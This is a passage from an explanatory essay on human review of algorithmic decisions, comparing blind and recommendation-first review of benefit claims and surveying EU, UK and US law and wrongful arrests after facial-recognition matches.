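The best choice depends on how an institution uses its people. The table compares three settings, using the running example and assuming that blind reviewers err independently.

| Setting | What the figures count | People see the recommendation first | Some or all judge blind | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of nine | Wrong decisions | 9.6% | 1.1% (the program votes afterward) | 10% |
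| Sign-off chain | The program's wrong refusals that take effect | 44% (three officials) | 15% (two officials, one of them blind) | 100% |
| One reviewer per claim | Wrong decisions | 13% | 7.2% (confirmation tree) | 10% |

Panels have the most to gain from independent judgment. The institution already pays nine people, so a blind vote requires little more than a change in procedure. Giving reviewers different programs or arguments for both sides makes sense mainly when they can't do the work without help.

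Consider a sign-off chain in which any official can stop a refusal. If all three officials see a wrong recommendation to refuse, the refusal gets through 0.76³ = 44% of the time, and probably more often, since later officials see the earlier signatures. If the chain has only two officials and one of them doesn't see the recommendation, the wrong refusal gets through 0.76 × 0.2 = 15% of the time. The shorter chain also stops more sound refusals, 25% instead of 17%, so the office needs someone to settle the objections. It is easiest to put the official who doesn't see the recommendation first, because there are no earlier signatures to hide.

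When each claim gets one reviewer, the confirmation tree is the most accurate arrangement in the table. Following the program alone leads to 100 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims and needs no reviewers. The tree prevents 28 of these errors but takes 1,260 human judgments, or 45 for each error prevented. An office without enough reviewers for this could use the tree only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

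Showing each reviewer the recommendation is the worst of the three arrangements on average, at 130 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. Following the program alone is better than the confirmation tree if the program is clearly more accurate than the reviewers, mistakes are easy to correct, and no group of claimants bears most of them. The six datasets in which the AI beat the tree suggest that the first condition may be common. The third is harder to meet. If all 100 of the program's errors fall on seasonal workers, the program alone decides all their claims wrongly, while the tree makes 36 errors on their claims and 36 on everyone else's.

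An office that follows the program alone should still give a random sample of claims to reviewers who don't see the program's recommendations, so that it can find such groups. It should also record the decisions as the program's, because a reviewer's signature would lead others to think the reviewer had judged the claim independently.

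## What the law requires of human review

Laws on automated decisions usually deal with a person's role in a single decision. Some require that a person be able to override the system, and others let the person affected ask for human review. The benefit office would satisfy such rules, because a reviewer considers every claim and can reject any recommendation. Its panel of nine would still be wrong on 9.6% of claims, because the rules apply to each decision separately and the errors come from what the reviewers share. Few laws address whether the people who approve a decision, or a thousand similar decisions, judged independently of one another.

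### Awareness of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*). These systems include programs that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. Effective oversight includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations.

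Knowing that an aid can be wrong is a weak remedy by itself. The students in Skitka's study knew this about their aid and still followed about 65% of its wrong directives. Article 14 also does not address how overseers' judgments relate to one another. An office could train all nine reviewers, give each an override button, and still have a follow rate of 0.7.

Regulators may struggle to tell whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle oversight requirements. An inspector can confirm that the override button exists and that staff attended a course. To learn whether the staff would catch a wrong recommendation, the inspector would need test claims or a hold-out, and Article 14 doesn't require either one.

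### Two people and one match

Article 14 requires more than one reviewer for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes comparing a face from security footage with a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention, if they consider the rule disproportionate.

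"Separately" could mean that neither person knows the other's answer, or only that each checks the match. Recital 73 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who will normally have seen the match. With the benefit office's numbers, two people who both see a wrong recommendation both accept it 58% of the time. This falls to 15% if one of them decides without seeing the recommendation, and to 4% if both do.

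Even blind judgment may not be enough to catch a false face match. A search returns the faces in the database that look most like the one in the footage, so a false match is usually someone who resembles the culprit. Two people who compare the same pair of photos see the same misleading resemblance, as the FBI's examiners did with the Madrid fingerprint.

A lawsuit in Florida describes how this can lead to a wrongful arrest. Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the complaint (ACLU of Florida, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach*, 2026), a facial recognition search of grainy footage had listed him as a possible match. An officer put his photo in a lineup, and a witness picked him. The complaint alleges that the officer's warrant application left out a license plate search indicating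 that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. These are one side's allegations, but the argument about the lineup doesn't depend on them.

According to the complaint, a witness who picks the software's suspect from a photo lineup repeats the software's error instead of corroborating the match, even if the witness doesn't know what the software found. The software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, while police normally choose the other photos for looking like the suspect. An innocent suspect will therefore tend to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup does.

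Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and pick an innocent one 10% of the time if police found him by means unrelated to his face. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6, which raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to 55%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a witness can judge blind and still add almost no evidence of guilt.

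The complaint lists 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial recognition matches. In more than half, a witness picked the falsely matched person from a photo lineup. Yu and Wessler write in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that in others, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of the photos. The list can't be used to calculate how often facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because some cases never become public and nobody has counted the searches that found the right person.

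One false match can also look like several separate investigations. Yu and Wessler describe how a member of an email list for police and private investigators ran a bank-fraud suspect's picture through facial recognition and got the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition, but police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. She spent six months in jail. Anyone comparing the files would have seen that three counties suspected her, but two of the files would not have shown that the suspicion came from the same search.

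Detroit and Indiana have rules that address this dependence. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man police wrongly arrested, Detroit officers can't request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law. Under these rules, the lineup doesn't count as an independent check on the match, even though a different person supplies it.

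Other rules require only some corroboration. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a false face recognition match. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). That rule protects people in Osorio's position, but it would help Dillon only if a court decided that picking a lookalike from a lineup is not corroboration.

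### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table combines the new dates from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* with the Omnibus's rule for older systems.

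| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy and most banned practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Most rules outside the high-risk chapter | August 2, 2026, or earlier |
| Article 14 for listed uses, such as benefits, credit scoring and remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 14 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 14 for older, unchanged systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

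A European benefit office could keep its existing program until August 2030 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private lender with an equally old system has no deadline unless the design changes significantly.

For now, employers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty by specifying that employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. The Act already forbids decisions that have adverse legal effects if they are based solely on the output of police live facial recognition. For most other decisions about individuals, data protection law is still the main protection.

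### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee, or another company, make the final decision. The EU Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

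SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

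The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would have no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA, which calculates the score, wouldn't have to give one and the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

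Such scoring is now unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In these cases people must have safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The judgment helps against correlated errors because it applies to SCHUFA, whose scores many lenders use. Someone who persuades one bank to ignore a wrong score still has the same score at every other bank, but a correction at SCHUFA can reach all of them. However, the judgment doesn't require banks to assess applicants independently, so ten banks could follow the same lawful score and all wrongly refuse the same person.

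Courts may also find it hard to say when a lender draws strongly on a score. The German court's finding resembles a match rate, and people can match a recommendation without being influenced by it, as the university admissions experiment showed. The court also didn't set a numerical threshold. At a follow rate of 0.5, the benefit office's reviewers would match 87% of recommendations, and even a very large panel couldn't correct the program's mistakes. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether those reviewers draw strongly on the program.

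### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has rewritten these rules. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Organisations may now make many significant decisions solely by automated means, though stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as the health data in a disability claim.

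Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision, so an office has a reason to describe its reviewers' involvement as meaningful. In the benefit office, that description is accurate for some claims but doubtful for others, and the reviewers' signatures don't show which.

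Article 22C also doesn't require the person who intervenes to judge the claim without seeing the program's recommendation. For a seasonal worker whose claim the program misreads, whether the reviewer has seen the recommendation matters more than whether anyone intervenes, because a reviewer who has seen it will probably repeat the mistake.

Public bodies have a further duty to inform themselves before making a decision, which courts trace to a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The education secretary had ordered the council to carry out a school reorganisation that its newly elected majority opposed. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a court should consider whether a minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

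This *Tameside* duty arguably applies to recommendations because it falls on whoever holds the legal power to decide. An official who merely endorses a recommendation is still using that power, so he needs enough information to answer the question himself. He learns little about whether the claimant can work from knowing that the program recommended refusal. If this is right, a public body can't avoid scrutiny just by having an official sign off on the program's recommendation.

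English courts largely let the public body decide how much inquiry is reasonable and intervene only if its choice was irrational. An office could argue that relying on its program is reasonable because the program is right more often than its reviewers. That argument is much weaker once the office has evidence that the program gets a particular kind of claim wrong. Even then, the duty to inquire concerns what each official knew, not whether the officials' errors were independent. Nine officials could each read the whole file, satisfy the duty and be misled by the same medical report.

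British equality law has come closer to requiring a check on the whole system. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had failed in its equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute. Checking the software for bias can reveal errors that many officers share. But the duty covers only legally protected characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, so it wouldn't necessarily help seasonal workers.

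### A principal basis for decisions

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets minimum safeguards for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include impact assessments, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

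Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using this definition to avoid the safeguards. Froude says the department decided that several tools presumed to be high-impact were not, because staff did not fully rely on their output. But a program can be a principal basis for decisions even if nobody relies on it fully. The benefit office's reviewers judge 30% of claims themselves, and the program still determines most outcomes.

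SCHUFA had similarly argued that someone else made the decision. The EU court looked at how strongly lenders relied on the score, whereas M-25-21 leaves agencies to classify their own tools.

Froude goes further and calls it a myth that people can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. This is too strong, since the admissions officers' decisions barely changed when they saw a different score. The amount of influence varies, so neither Froude's argument nor the department's assurance can establish how much a particular tool influences its reviewers, though the department could measure it.

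One disputed tool is a set of surveillance towers that detect people near the border and alert agents. DHS says the AI only reports that something is there. Froude replies that the alerts determine where armed agents go. Human review helps with false alarms, because an agent can see on arrival that the system mistook a cow for a person. But agents can't review what the towers fail to flag, so everyone who depends on the alerts misses the same things.

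### Whether people can do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to use and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

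Some people do oversee algorithms well. The child welfare workers in De-Arteaga's study were less likely to follow wrong scores, and one in ten judges in Angelova's study improved on the algorithm. Green's proposal allows for these cases, because agencies would show that their own staff have this ability instead of assuming it.

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A responsible official can hear evidence the program never had, explain the decision and answer for it in court. Osorio can sue the detective who arrested him, and the judge refused the detective immunity at this stage. A right of appeal also helps someone who receives a wrong decision, even if the first reviewer missed the error.

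Holding one official responsible can leave the common source of the error in place. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the department defended its facial recognition software and blamed a detective's handling of the photo lineup. The department also changed its procedures, which probably mattered more than blaming the detective, since other detectives could have made the same mistake.

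The reply is a good reason to keep human review, but not to treat a reviewer's signature as evidence that a decision is correct. Appeals correct errors one at a time, and only for people who complain. Green's proposal could expose a shared error sooner, depending on what evidence agencies had to provide. If the benefit office only had to test its reviewers individually, it could truthfully report that the program had raised their accuracy from 80% to 87%, without checking whether they made the same errors.
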